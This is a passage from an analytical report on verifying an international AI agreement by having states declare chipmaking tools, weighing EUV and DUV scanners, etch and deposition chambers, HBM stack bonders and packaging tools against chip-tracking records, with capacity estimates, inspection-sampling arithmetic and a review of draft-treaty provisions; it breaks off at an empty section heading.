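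Etch chambers are also specialised. *Self-aligned quadruple patterning to meet requirements for fins with high density* describes a process that uses a fluorine plasma to etch the spacers, an oxygen plasma to remove the first mandrels and a chlorine plasma to remove the second. A fab might have plenty of etch chambers and still be short of one kind, so counting them all together gives a valid ceiling on output, but a looser one than counting each kind separately.

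Some etch and deposition tools also work across several chip generations, as Khan noted. *Protecting the Foundation* (McGuire, 2025), testimony to a US congressional subcommittee, describes a group of "node-agnostic" tools that can make both advanced and mature chips. The group includes all DUV scanners, so the same objection applies to lithography where chips are made without EUV. However, an inspector can count the scanners in an afternoon, while counting etch and deposition tools takes longer.

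Memory fabs make the ratio of etch tools to scanners harder to interpret. DRAM makers use a spacer process similar to quadruple patterning for their finest metal lines (Chen, *Self-Aligned Spacer Patterning for Minimum Pitch Metal in DRAM*). Makers of 3D NAND, the flash memory in solid-state drives, also need specialised etch tools. A high ratio could therefore mean hidden AI logic or an ordinary memory fab. An inspector in the fab could tell which by examining the wafers, but someone comparing sales records could not.

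The objection that these tools are quick to obtain is weaker than it was. In January 2026, the market-research firm TrendForce reported that Naura, China's largest toolmaker, had orders scheduled through the first quarter of 2027. A state that wanted to add several hundred chambers quickly might have to take them from other fabs.

### Who makes the tools

According to CSET, American companies had 59 percent of the dry etch market in 2024, Japanese companies 29 percent and Chinese companies 11 percent. The Chinese share had been about 2 percent in 2019. In deposition, the Chinese share rose from 2 to 7 percent. These are shares of worldwide sales, and Chinese suppliers have a much larger share inside China. TrendForce's *China’s Domestic Chip Equipment Adoption Beats 2025 Target at 35%* (2026) cites industry figures in which domestic tools made up 35 percent of the equipment used there in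 2025, with etch and deposition both above 40 percent, measurement tools at 25 percent and lithography at 18 percent. The lithography figure is surprisingly high, since CSET found that Chinese companies had gained almost none of the world lithography market, and it probably reflects simpler machines.

Chinese toolmakers' share is likely to keep growing. TrendForce reports that by the end of 2025 the Chinese authorities required chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from local suppliers, under an unannounced rule. Naura ranked fifth among the world's toolmakers by sales in 2025, up from eighth in 2022, according to China Daily's *Three Chinese firms enter world semiconductor industry top 20* (2026). An inspector checking a Chinese declaration against sellers' records would increasingly have to rely on sellers in China.

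Tools from different countries can also replace each other. Ball (2025), in *Export Control Loopholes*, told the same subcommittee that Tokyo Electron could sell Chinese fabs tools that do the same job as restricted American ones. According to McGuire, a congressional investigation found that ASML's and Tokyo Electron's revenue from Chinese customers off-limits to American sellers more than tripled between 2022 and 2024. Such substitution undermines an American ban, but it matters less for a declaration that both Japan and the United States have joined, because the register would also include the replacement tools.

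Chinese toolmakers are weaker at the advanced end, though it is hard to say by how much. TrendForce (2026) reported in February that Naura was mass-producing 28-nanometre etch tools while AMEC was testing 14-nanometre equipment at SMIC. In January it had reported that an AMEC etch tool was in validation on TSMC's advanced lines for 5-nanometre chips. Both reports could be true, since a chip needs many different etches and a tool may be good enough for one but not others. By April, TrendForce's *China Semicon Equipment* (2026) described early Chinese tools capable of 7-nanometre work, but said their makers lacked the close exchange with fabs needed to qualify them for high yields.

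Atomic layer deposition tools, which build a film one layer of atoms at a time, do much better on this test. Fabs usually make spacers with these tools, and Chinese companies had less than 1 percent of the market for them in 2024. If an agreement added only one class of tool to immersion scanners, this would probably be the best choice, because foreign sales records should still account for nearly all of these tools and every self-aligned process needs spacers. However, Dolejsi notes that fabs can also deposit spacers by chemical vapour deposition, where Chinese companies already have 7 percent of the market, and a fab that used only print-and-etch would need no spacers.

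### What is holding back SMIC's advanced lines

If etch and deposition tools limited SMIC's output today, the case for declaring them would be much stronger. The evidence on this is mixed.

China does not seem to have lacked immersion scanners recently. McGuire testified that it bought 90 in 2024, up from 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022. Ball said that Chinese companies had stockpiled some scanners bought for older chips and moved others to more advanced lines. SMIC's dependence on outside help may matter more than the number of scanners it has. McGuire doubts that China could keep its DUV scanners running without ASML's engineers.

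The MATCH Act, a US bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed by 36 votes to 8 in April 2026, would stop exports of immersion scanners to the whole of China, according to Tom's Hardware. Before passing it, the committee removed a proposed ban on cryogenic etch. If the bill became law, Chinese fabs would have a stronger reason to choose the patterning methods that use the fewest exposures and to buy more etch and deposition tools.

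American rules have already cut SMIC's most advanced fab off from American etch and deposition tools. In his testimony, McGuire says that tools and maintenance from allied countries have helped fabs in this position expand and improve their yields. He also says that China may need both EUV scanners and advanced American etch and deposition equipment to make 5-nanometre chips. He doesn't separate the effects of the two, or say whether SMIC has too few etch tools overall or only too few that are good enough.

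Yield is a more direct explanation for low output. Rajesh Krishnamurthy, an analyst at TechInsights quoted by 3DTested, expects N+3 to face "significant yield challenges", mainly because of the very fine metal lines that SMIC makes with DUV multipatterning. Ahmad and Wagner find that N+3 matches the density of TSMC's 6-nanometre process but is more complex and harder to control. A low yield reduces the output ceilings set by scanners, etchers and deposition tools by the same proportion, so it doesn't change which ceiling is lowest. An inspector who assumed a normal yield would overestimate SMIC's output whichever of these tools the agreement counted.

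Measurement tools affect yield because quadruple patterning works only if the fab can detect tiny errors in the spacing of its lines. McGuire says that American and allied companies supply all of the most advanced measurement machines. This makes the machines a good target for an export ban. They are a poor basis for a ceiling on output, however, because a fab can measure fewer wafers and accept more defects.

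None of these analyses counts SMIC's etch or deposition chambers, so they cannot show that either type of tool is the bottleneck. Huawei's output of AI accelerators also depends on its supply of HBM. The case for adding these tools therefore depends less on a known shortage at SMIC than on what other fabs would need to start making the same chips. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing both N+3 and its predecessor to Hua Hong, another Chinese chipmaker, at the government's direction. Hua Hong already makes 28-nanometre chips, and if it converts some of that capacity to either process, the first sign might be new etch and deposition chambers around scanners it already has.

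## The case for declaring memory-stacking and packaging tools

Memory-stacking and packaging tools are used for AI chips more of the time than scanners, etchers or deposition tools are, because, as Epoch AI notes, manufacturers produce HBM and CoWoS packages almost exclusively for AI. But these tools are cheap and quick to buy, and ordinary packaging plants use some of them for the same jobs.

### How memory makers build an HBM stack

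An HBM stack starts as ordinary DRAM. According to Applied Materials' *HBM*, a conventional DRAM chip takes about 700 process steps and HBM adds about 19, ten on the front of the wafer and nine on the back. Most of these extra steps make through-silicon vias, copper wires that run vertically through a die and carry power and data to the die above.

All the HBM makers form the vias partway through the wafer's production, before adding the upper layers of wiring (Hsu 2025, *Advancements in HBM Process Technology*). A deep silicon etcher cuts holes about 5 microns wide, switching rapidly between etching the silicon and coating the walls to protect them. One deposition tool lines each hole with an insulator, another adds a thin base of metal, and a plating tool fills the hole with copper.

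Lam Research and Applied Materials, both American, sell many of these machines. In an interview for *Making sure that AI and High Bandwidth Memory stack up* (Alsop, 2024), a Lam executive said that all the major memory makers use Lam's tools to etch, line and fill vias. Applied Materials says it receives more than half of spending on HBM packaging equipment. Both companies are describing their own market position, so they may be overstating it.

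After forming bumps on the front of the wafer, the fab attaches the wafer to a temporary carrier and grinds the back until the silicon is very thin. A "reveal" etch exposes the ends of the vias, and the fab adds bumps there too. The top die in a stack has no vias because nothing sits above it. Patel, Xie and Bennett (2025), in *Scaling the Memory Wall*, call via equipment the main bottleneck in converting an ordinary DRAM line to HBM. They say the industry now quotes HBM capacity as via capacity, so an inspector could use the same unit.

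Next, a bonder stacks eight or twelve DRAM dies on a base die that controls them. At Samsung and Micron, it presses each die onto a film at more than 300°C before adding the next. SK hynix completes the stack, melts all the solder joints at once, then fills the gaps with moulding compound. For 12-die stacks, its bonders also press each die, but at a lower temperature. Patel, Xie and Bennett consider SK hynix's method far more productive, so a bonder there can probably stack more HBM than the same machine at Samsung or Micron.

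The memory maker then tests the stack, because one bad stack can ruin a package whose other parts all work. The process takes more than six months from starting the wafer to final packaging, according to TrendForce (2024), and its yield is 20 to 30 percent lower than that of DDR5, the standard memory in servers and PCs.

### Who makes the stack bonders, and what they cost

Most HBM makers use thermocompression bonders, which join dies with heat and pressure. Hanmi Semiconductor of South Korea was SK hynix's only supplier of these bonders until late 2024, when ASMPT of Singapore became the second. Hanwha Semitech, another Korean company, followed in 2025. According to TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Places HBM4 TC Bonder Order With ASMPT* (2025), SK hynix was using about 50 bonders for HBM4, the newest generation, by December 2025. About half came from ASMPT, and none of Hanwha's were in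 use.

ASMPT's bonders have two bonding heads and cost about 4 billion won (roughly $2.6 million) each. In June 2026, SK hynix ordered equipment worth 44.2 billion won ($28.7 million) from Hanmi, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix orders new equipment worth $28.7 mil. for next-gen HBM4* (2026). TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Places 44.2bn Won TC Bonder Order with Hanmi* (2026) cites an estimate of about 15 bonders at 3 billion won ($2 million) each. Kang (2026), in a news report on the same order, writes that Hanmi had to deliver them by early September, three months after SK hynix placed it.

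### How TSMC assembles the package

In the original version of CoWoS, TSMC makes the interposer's vias with the same kinds of tools that memory makers use, then builds several layers of copper wiring on top. A scanner can print at most 26 by 33 millimetres in one exposure, so TSMC stitches several exposures together to make each interposer (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023, *AI Capacity Constraints*).

Flip-chip bonders attach the logic dies and HBM stacks to the interposer wafer, and other machines mould the assembly. TSMC then turns the wafer over and grinds the interposer to about 100 microns to expose its vias. It adds larger solder bumps to the back and cuts the wafer into separate packages. A final round of bonding attaches each package to a substrate, which connects it to the server's circuit board.

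Some companies use thermocompression bonders for this last step. RTTNews' *ASMPT Secures Major Order For 19 C2S TCB Tools* reports that an assembly partner of "the leading foundry", presumably TSMC, ordered 19 of them from ASMPT. ASMPT is the partner's only supplier of these machines.

### Why these tools track AI output closely

If nearly all of a tool's work is for AI chips, as with the bonders in the invented example near the start, a cautious inspector who assumes that all of it is will be only slightly wrong. AI already accounted for the vast majority of demand for CoWoS in 2023, though it has other customers, including makers of networking chips.

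The same tools matter whether the logic dies are made with an EUV scanner or by multipatterning. Huawei's HBM affiliates are XMC, which makes the memory wafers, and SJ Semiconductor, which packages them. In August 2025, Patel, Xie and Bennett described the two companies' capacity as still at research scale. They expected CXMT, China's leading DRAM maker, to match Micron's via capacity by the end of that year. An inspector could count via etchers and bonders at all of these companies without knowing how the logic dies were made.

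Packaging also comes last, so it is harder to get around a ceiling by stockpiling parts. In 2023, Nvidia ordered many H100 wafers well before it needed them, and TSMC stored them until the rest of the supply chain could turn them into finished chips. Stored dies can raise a later year's output above what that year's scanners could support, but they still have to pass through packaging tools.

HBM stacks are easy to store too. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million of them to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, enough for 875,000 chips with eight stacks each. A count of China's packaging tools would have covered all of these chips, unlike a count of its stack bonders. Some Chinese buyers also remove HBM from finished packages to reuse it, according to Patel, Xie and Bennett, and those stacks need to be packaged again.

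### Which tools to put on the register

| Tool | Job | Makers include | Worth declaring? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep silicon etchers | Cut vias in HBM and silicon interposers | Lam Research, AMEC, Naura | Yes, by chamber |
| Stack bonders | Join DRAM dies into HBM | Hanmi, ASMPT, Hanwha Semitech | Yes, by bonding head |
| Package bonders | Attach dies to interposers, and interposers to substrates | ASMPT, Besi | Yes, with each machine's use recorded |
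| Plating tools | Fill vias with copper and form bumps | Lam Research, Applied Materials, Naura | Only as a cross-check |
| Liner and metal deposition tools | Coat the walls of vias | Lam Research, Applied Materials, Naura | No, similar tools work throughout a fab |
| Packaging scanners and coaters | Print wiring layers | Veeco, Tokyo Electron | No, phone packages need them too |
| Grinders, ovens and moulding tools | Thin wafers, melt solder and encase dies | U-Precision (grinders) | No, too common |

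The main reason to leave out so many of these tools is that phone chips need them too. TSMC and others package phone processors by a method called fan-out, which uses deposition, plating, grinding, moulding, die placement and wiring. A register of every machine that does these jobs would be long, and much of it would have nothing to do with AI.

### The American definitions of December 2024

A register needs a legal definition of each tool class, and American export rules are a starting point. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and some HBM-making tools to China and other countries under an American arms embargo.

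The rule defines HBM as any memory stack with more than 2 gigabytes per second of bandwidth per square millimetre of area, whether or not it follows the industry's HBM standard. Every HBM stack in production at the time exceeded this threshold. The Bureau chose bandwidth density because a limit on each stack's total bandwidth would have let chip designers use more, smaller stacks instead. The definition excludes HBM already packaged with a processor, which other controls cover.

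The rule describes two kinds of etcher. Via etchers are designed to cut holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide, at more than 7 microns a minute and with less than 2 percent variation. The Bureau believes the depth-to-width requirement separates vias for advanced packaging from those in older products. Reveal etchers expose the vias after grinding, and the rule covers those that can both detect when to stop and correct for uneven thickness. The rule's list of tool changes does not include bonders, so an agreement would have to write its own definition for them.

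The thresholds also allow a rough estimate of how many via etchers an AI build-up needs. A hole 5 microns wide and ten times as deep would take about seven minutes to cut at 7 microns a minute. One chamber etching for 90 percent of the year could therefore process about

$$\frac{525{,}600 \times 0.9}{50/7} \approx 66{,}000 \text{ wafers}$$

Patel estimated that a gigawatt of Rubin chips would need 170,000 DRAM wafers. If all of them became HBM, etching their vias in a year would take fewer than three chambers. Time spent on loading and cleaning would raise that number, and faster machines would lower it. Either way, inspectors would need a very complete list, because a single undeclared machine with several chambers could etch vias for more than a gigawatt of chips a year.

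The rule also includes a system for counting stacks. Companies based in the United States or allied countries may send less advanced HBM to certain packaging sites in China without a licence. If the site's owner is not from one of these countries, the finished packages must return to the exporter, which checks that they contain as many stacks as it sent. If the counts differ by more than 1 percent, the exporter may not ship more HBM to that site until it resolves the discrepancy. If it can't, it must report the discrepancy to the Bureau within 60 days of finding it. Inspectors could similarly compare a country's HBM supply with its packaged chips to check a ceiling inferred from tools.

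A follow-up rule in January 2025 used HBM as a sign that a chip might be for AI. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff, a fab that packages an advanced chip outside China can help clear it by attesting that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The limit is higher if the package contains no HBM.

### How stack height and yield change the ceiling

One objection to counting bonders is that the number of bonds per chip keeps changing. An H100 with five working stacks of eight DRAM dies needs 40 bonds. Nvidia's newer B300 has 288 gigabytes of HBM in eight stacks, which works out at 12 dies per stack and 96 bonds. The same bonders could therefore supply fewer than half as many B300s as H100s.

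Failed bonds add to this. If a chip has *m* stacks of *h* DRAM dies, a share *y* of bonds succeeds and the maker discovers failures only after finishing a stack, the number of bonds per good chip is

$$k = \frac{m \times h}{y^h}$$

The table gives the result for a chip with eight stacks.

| DRAM dies per stack | No failures | 99 percent of bonds succeed | 98 percent of bonds succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
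| 8 | 64 | 69 | 75 |
| 12 | 96 | 108 | 122 |
| 16 | 128 | 150 | 177 |

Stack height affects output much more than yield does over this range. An inspector can learn the height from a product's specifications or by cutting open a chip, while yield is a trade secret. For a 12-die stack, assuming that every bond succeeds would overstate output by 13 percent if 99 percent succeed, and by 27 percent if 98 percent do. Patel, Xie and Bennett warn that real yields fall faster than this formula implies, because small defects build up in taller stacks. But they also think HBM makers lose more to problems on the wafer than in stacking. Bad dies that makers catch before stacking take up no bonder time.

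Bonder speed is harder to determine because it depends on the number of heads and on whether the factory uses SK hynix's method or the slower one. Inspectors would probably have to time the machines themselves.

Package size affects the CoWoS ceiling in a similar way. The largest interposers in 2023 were about 3.5 times the area a scanner can print at once, so a 300 mm wafer could hold at most 23. TSMC was working on a version six times the scanner's print area, which would cut the maximum to 13. A ceiling stated in wafers would need converting again for each new design.

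### Cheap tools and short delivery times

For the price of one EUV scanner, a state could buy at least 150 of Hanmi's bonders. Bonders also only have to place dies to within a few microns, or under one micron in some cases, while scanners work to within nanometres. This lower precision makes it easier for new companies to enter the market, and Hanmi lost its monopoly at SK hynix within months.

Supply can also grow quickly. By July 2024, Hanmi could make 22 bonders a month, or 264 a year, and was planning for 420 a year, according to Asia Business Daily's *'HBM Boom' Equipment Sales Surge*. In December 2025, TrendForce reported that SK hynix had about 50 bonders in use for HBM4 and was likely to order around 100 more in March 2026, which would roughly triple its stock.

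Via lines grow more slowly. In 2023, TrendForce's *Suppliers Amp Up Production, HBM Bit Supply Projected to Soar by 105%* put delivery and testing of new via equipment at 9 to 12 months. By August 2026, worldwide lead times for etch and deposition tools in general had reached 12 months, according to TrendForce, though AMEC could deliver in about nine. Declaring via etchers as well as bonders would therefore make the HBM ceiling steadier.

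The bonder market is small enough to track. ASMPT expects worldwide sales of thermocompression bonders to pass $1 billion a year by 2027. At the prices SK hynix pays, $1 billion would buy about 400 to 500 machines. Some sales are already public. For example, Hanmi disclosed the June 2026 order, its buyer and its delivery date in a regulatory filing.

Customers also depend on suppliers to keep the machines running. In April 2025, Hanmi withdrew about 60 engineers from SK hynix, apparently to protest SK hynix's purchases from Hanwha. Patel, Xie and Bennett thought that, without the engineers, SK hynix would have become unable to ship its main HBM products within months or even weeks. A hidden bonder line would need its own source of maintenance.

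China may soon have a domestic supply chain for the tools that make high-bandwidth memory (HBM). TrendForce's *HBM Etching Equipment Said to Enter a Super Cycle* (2026) lists Chinese suppliers for most stages of HBM production. Naura sells deep silicon etchers, deposition tools and plating tools, U-Precision sells grinders, and Maxwell offers bonders for a newer method that joins dies without solder bumps. According to TrendForce, AMEC said in 2025 that its via etchers were ready for mass production. CXMT had also stockpiled many tools before export controls tightened. Foreign sales records would show some of that stockpile, but inspectors would have to visit Chinese factories to count the domestic machines.

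### Outside assembly firms and borrowed machines

TSMC dominates this kind of packaging, but other companies offer similar processes. In June 2025, DIGITIMES forecast capacity for 1.3 million wafers in 2026, with about 360,000 of them (28 percent) using processes similar to CoWoS. It expected both Amkor, an American assembly firm, and SJ Semiconductor to expand. A declaration limited to TSMC could miss much of this capacity, so states would have to declare the tools wherever they are.

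The tools for one package may also belong to two companies in different countries, because the assembly firms ASE and Amkor have to buy silicon interposers from a chip fab such as UMC. An inspector would need to know who supplies whom before combining the companies' ceilings.

A more serious problem is that TSMC can add CoWoS capacity without buying much equipment. Patel, Xie and Wong wrote in 2023 that TSMC could use spare fan-out capacity from phone chips for some CoWoS steps. In December 2025, TrendForce reported that TSMC was moving existing equipment to make more of the original version of CoWoS. Epoch AI found that almost all finished CoWoS packages are used for AI, but many of the machines that make them could be used for other products.

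Package bonders share this weakness. In June, ASMPT (2026) announced an order for eight thermocompression bonders to make processors for both PCs and data centres. If inspectors counted only the bonders on CoWoS lines, a company could move others in after the count. But if they counted every package bonder, the ceiling would include machines that have never handled an AI chip.

Stack bonders are a better choice because makers build them specifically for HBM, and via etchers at memory companies are nearly as specific to it. But a country that imports its HBM needs neither tool, so the agreement would have to count that country's package bonders and accept a looser ceiling there.

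## The case for declaring several tool classes, and for counting chips instead

Declaring only one class of tool always leaves a gap. A declaration of EUV scanners would miss SMIC, and a declaration of stack bonders would miss any country that imports its HBM. Some proposals instead call for monitoring many stages of production, while others rely mainly on a record of every chip.

### Article VI of the draft agreement

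*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* covers chipmaking in Article VI, under which a technical body working for all the signatories would monitor chip plants and the key inputs to chip production. The monitoring would run from the fabrication of HBM and logic chips through testing, packaging and assembly. A plant would have to stop making AI chips for as long as the body could not track its output. The article leaves the details, including which plants to cover and how to monitor them, to an annex that nobody has written yet.

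The notes to the article suggest adding EUV scanners as a key input. Elsewhere, the draft defines chipmaking equipment much more broadly, as anything used to fabricate, test, assemble or package AI chips. It names lithography, deposition, etch, measurement, test and advanced packaging tools, and again leaves the full list to an annex.

This definition matters mainly for sales. Signatories could normally expect approval to sell each other AI chips, but not the tools for making them. Every member of an executive council, initially just the United States and China, would have to approve a tool sale, and they would consider whether the buyer might divert the tool or leave the agreement. The draft is stricter about tools because an AI chip is useful for only a few years, while a fab can make chips for many. Without the stricter rule, a state could join, build up a chip industry and then withdraw.

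Article VI does not require an inventory of the tools that fabs already own, but the draft does require one for chips. Within 120 days, each state would have to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and update the register at least every 90 days. Because scanners stay in use for decades, a tool register that began with new sales would miss most existing capacity for a long time. Inspectors would see some installed machines on visits, but only at plants that the technical body had already identified as actual or potential makers of AI chips.

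The draft also leaves sales between signatories unrestricted if the equipment is for making non-AI chips. This exemption is hard to apply to an immersion scanner, which can print car chips one month and AI chips the next. An annex that listed machines by model, regardless of the buyer's stated use, would avoid this problem.

### Baker's accounts of chipmaking machines

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes a scheme that covers installed machines. States would report the location, specifications and serial numbers of their cutting-edge AI chips and of the machines that make them. Baker wants to show that methods from nuclear arms control could verify these reports, and says the scheme is not a policy suggestion. The scheme does not specify which machines to include.

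The checks depend on how a state might try to make chips in secret:

| Method of cheating | Checks |
|---|---|
| Declare the machines but under-report their output | Instruments on the machines or their power supply, monitoring of material purchases, permanent checks at the fab's gates |
| Put undeclared machines in a declared fab | Inspections of the fab, comparison of the building with its plans to find secret rooms, purchase monitoring, gate checks |
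| Build an undeclared fab | Satellites and other intelligence, suppliers' sales records, inspections of suspect sites |

Counters on EUV scanners would remove some of the guesswork from the capacity model. Public figures leave a scanner's real speed very uncertain, but a counter would record its passes directly. It would not show whether a pass printed an AI chip or a phone chip, so the inspector would still have to find out how the fab divides its time. Installing counters on a few hundred EUV scanners looks much more practical than on many thousands of etch chambers.

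Gate checks would probably work better for large tools going in than for chips coming out. The draft agreement cites the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which inspectors could weigh, and sometimes X-ray, vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile as they left certain plants. An EUV scanner arrives in many large crates, while a finished chip is small and inspectors could tell little about what it can do by looking at it. A bonder falls between the two, since it could arrive in an ordinary lorry with other factory equipment.

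The nuclear record suggests that undeclared fabs are the biggest worry. Baker found no state that had tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under comprehensive safeguards by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). But the same system repeatedly failed to find undeclared facilities. The IAEA learned of those in Syria, North Korea and Iran mainly from intelligence agencies. Toolmakers' sales records could help reveal a secret fab, because it still has to get its machines from somewhere.

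The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is a precedent for monitoring equipment as well as the material it produces. The deal called for the IAEA to monitor the places where Iran made centrifuges and stored its spare ones. It also required Iran to get approval through a United Nations channel before importing a wide range of nuclear-related equipment.

### What other proposals include

Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals for verifying or enforcing AI agreements. According to their table, three include fab inspections and two include export controls on fab equipment, but none include both. Chip tracking is much more common, with six proposals covering chip production and seven including a registry of chip locations. The table has no category for an inventory of installed tools.

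The table slightly understates the interest in tools. It lists only fab inspections for *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, but that report also recommends multilateral export controls on chipmaking equipment, so at least one of the eight combines the two.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect equipment tracking to become more useful as the amount of computing power needed to violate an agreement falls. Better algorithms will let developers build dangerous systems with fewer chips, so an agreement would have to lower its limits over time. Today, a fab that can make frontier AI chips would be too large and complex to keep secret. With lower limits, a smaller and simpler fab might be enough to violate the agreement.

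Suppose, using invented numbers, that a fab makes an older type of chip with a tenth of an H100's performance and gets 30 good chips from each wafer. It would need about 3,300 wafers to match 10,000 H100s, but only 33 to match 100. A fab making chips this old would not need EUV scanners, so a declaration could cover the fab only if it included older scanners or the etch and deposition tools used with them.

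This benefit may come too late to save an agreement, though. Koopmanschap and Barten think hidden data centres would defeat it before hidden fabs did. Satellites can usually spot a data centre with 10,000 H100s if nobody is trying to conceal it, but 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container, which would be harder to find than even a small fab. The case for a longer list of tools is stronger if states start early, because inspectors would then need to search only for chips that were already missing when the agreement began.

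### Counting chips from the factory

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* favours tracking AI chips from the time they are made. It mainly compares this with searching for data centres, rather than with declaring tools. Developers may be able to train one model across many sites, and a site with 5,000 H100s draws only about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. Finding all such sites would be difficult, whereas fewer than 20 fabs make cutting-edge AI chips.

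The report also argues that chips are closer to what an agreement would regulate. Most data centres contain no AI chips, so inspecting all of them would waste effort and intrude on unrelated work. The same objection applies to scanners and etch tools, which are used mostly for other products. But the report suggests tracking EUV scanners as well as chips, and says that tracking such critical components could probably prevent secret chip production for years.

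According to nacicankaya's *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, TSMC may already have the record this approach needs. Under an industry standard from 2013, a fab can give each die a permanent identifier by blowing tiny fuses while the die is still on the wafer. The identifier typically records the production lot, the wafer and the die's position on it. An inspector can read the identifier through test pins on the circuit board, without opening the chip's package. Rewriting it would require exposing the silicon and rebuilding parts of the circuit with an ion beam.

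The claim that TSMC has a complete archive of these identifiers is an inference from normal industry practice, and nacicankaya cites no confirmation from the company. The inference is reasonable, since a fab needs this kind of information to trace defects. If it is right, inspectors could get an exact count of chips, which is much better than an upper limit.

The blog post proposes protecting the archive with a hash, a short string of characters calculated from the whole record. If anyone changed a single entry, the record would no longer match the hash. TSMC could publish a new hash after each batch of chips and keep the identifiers private until inspectors needed them.

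A hash cannot show where the chips went or prove that the record was complete when TSMC published the hash, and TSMC's archive would not include chips made by SMIC. nacicankaya considers a false original record far-fetched, because a government would have had to start making secret chips, and pressure TSMC into hiding them, before it had much reason to. That argument is fairly convincing for chips TSMC has already made, but less so for chips made after an agreement begins, when governments would have an obvious reason to hide some.

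### When chip records are missing, withheld or false

Tool declarations are most useful as a check on chip records, because much of the evidence comes from different companies. If a country's tools can make at most *C* chips in a year and its records show *D*, then

$$\text{unrecorded chips} \leq C - D$$

Suppose the records show a million chips. If the country's tools could have made at most 1.3 million, it could have hidden no more than 300,000. If they could have made 20 million, the tool count is almost worthless as a check. Counting tools is therefore a good backup only where the tools could have made few more chips than the records show.

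Some records will be missing because nobody kept them, or because a fab began production before the agreement. Inspectors could use toolmakers' delivery dates to work out the most that such a fab could have made in earlier years. This could help narrow the search for existing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think roughly a million of these may be unaccounted for.

Companies may keep other records private. TSMC and Nvidia owe part of their lead to trade secrets, and Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expect both the companies and their governments to resist any mutual verification of chipmaking that might reveal those secrets. If a fab refused to share its production records, ASML could still report how many scanners it had delivered there. If a state left the agreement, its chip records would stop at once, but the last scanner count would remain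 useful for a while because the state could add scanners only as fast as it could obtain them.

Records can also be false. A state could compromise chips at the design, foundry or packaging stage across a whole production run, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). A state with that much control over a plant could perhaps give two chips the same identifier, put one in a declared data centre and hide the other. An inspector who saw only the first would find nothing wrong, but the second would still have used scanner time, HBM and a place on a packaging line.

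Declaring several classes makes this kind of cheating harder, for much the same reason that Khan wanted to control several at once: a secret production line needs machines of every class. If the chance of noticing undeclared tools in class *i* is *d*, and the checks are independent, the chance of noticing at least one class is

$$1 - \prod_i (1 - d_i)$$

Suppose inspectors have a 90 percent chance of noticing undeclared EUV scanners, 30 percent for etch tools and 20 percent for bonders. Checking all three raises the chance of noticing at least one violation from 90 to 94 percent. If the chance for scanners is only 50 percent on the DUV route, where they are easier to obtain, adding the same two classes raises it to 72 percent. These numbers are invented, but a longer list is probably more useful where EUV scanners aren't needed. The gain would be smaller if one trick, such as bribing an inspection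 team, could defeat all the checks.

### The costs of a longer list

The number of sites is probably manageable. Baker reports that the IAEA carried out about 2,900 inspections a year in 2019 and 2020. Monthly visits to 20 fabs would require 240 inspections a year. Adding monthly visits to another 100 memory, packaging and toolmaking plants would bring the total to 1,440, about half the IAEA's number.

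Checking all the machines at those sites is harder. Inspectors can check chips by choosing entries at random from a declared list and asking to see them, which shows whether any are missing. With tools, the main worry is an extra machine that isn't on the list, so inspectors would have to choose machines on the factory floor and look up their serial numbers in the list. In a large plant where 5 percent of the machines were undeclared, checking 45 at random would give a 90 percent chance of finding at least one. If only 1 percent were undeclared, they would have to check about 230 for the same chance. Sampling would miss machines in a hidden room, so inspectors would also need to compare the building with its plans.

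A longer list also needs cooperation from more companies and governments. The Netherlands could supply the sales records for every EUV scanner, but declaring etchers and bonders would involve toolmakers from the United States, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and China. Monitoring the fabs already requires an arrangement with Taiwan, which could not easily sign a treaty alongside China. The draft agreement notes that Taiwan accepts IAEA inspections without being a party to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty.

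Secrecy is a more serious objection, because a detailed tool list is itself sensitive. The mix of etch and deposition chambers in a fab gives clues about how it patterns its finest layers, which is partly why inspectors want the list and why a competitor would too. A count of scanners reveals less. Visits add to the risk because inspectors may notice things they did not come to see, a problem that Harack and colleagues describe as a key concern in Cold War arms control. They are optimistic about data centres, where an inspector would see little beyond the layout and the hardware, but a fab contains more sensitive information.

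States could reduce the exposure by giving the list to a neutral body that would tell the other signatories only the resulting ceiling. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) recommends neutral verifiers and privacy-preserving data sharing to overcome the industry's secrecy, with the strongest checks reserved for the most critical chips. A state could also publish a hash of its full tool list and reveal only the entries that inspectors select. Even without new technology, the list would not have to be public. The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the coordinates and site diagrams of their strategic weapons under a classified agreement.

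More entries would also mean more innocent mistakes. Fabs sell used machines, strip them for parts, add chambers and leave new tools in storage. If 1 percent of entries were wrong in a given year, a register of 340 EUV scanners would have three or four discrepancies, while a register of 10,000 etch chambers (AMEC alone has nearly that many installed) would have 100. Investigating each one would be slow. But if inspectors tolerated errors of up to 1 percent, a state could hide 100 chambers, two and a half times the average number AMEC has on each production line that uses its tools.

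An agreement could limit this work by requiring a full inventory of scanners but only sales notices for etchers, deposition tools and bonders. Inspectors would not have to count every chamber, and the notices would still give some warning that a fab was expanding or changing its process. But the notices would not cover machines installed before the agreement, and in China they would depend increasingly on reports from Chinese toolmakers.

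## Which stage has limited output on each production route since 2023

A list of several tool classes gives a tight upper limit on chip output only if it includes the class whose capacity runs out first. Chipmakers rarely announce which class that is, so outsiders have to infer it from prices, orders and estimates of output. They can usually narrow it down only to the logic, memory or packaging stage.

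### How to tell that a stage is the limit

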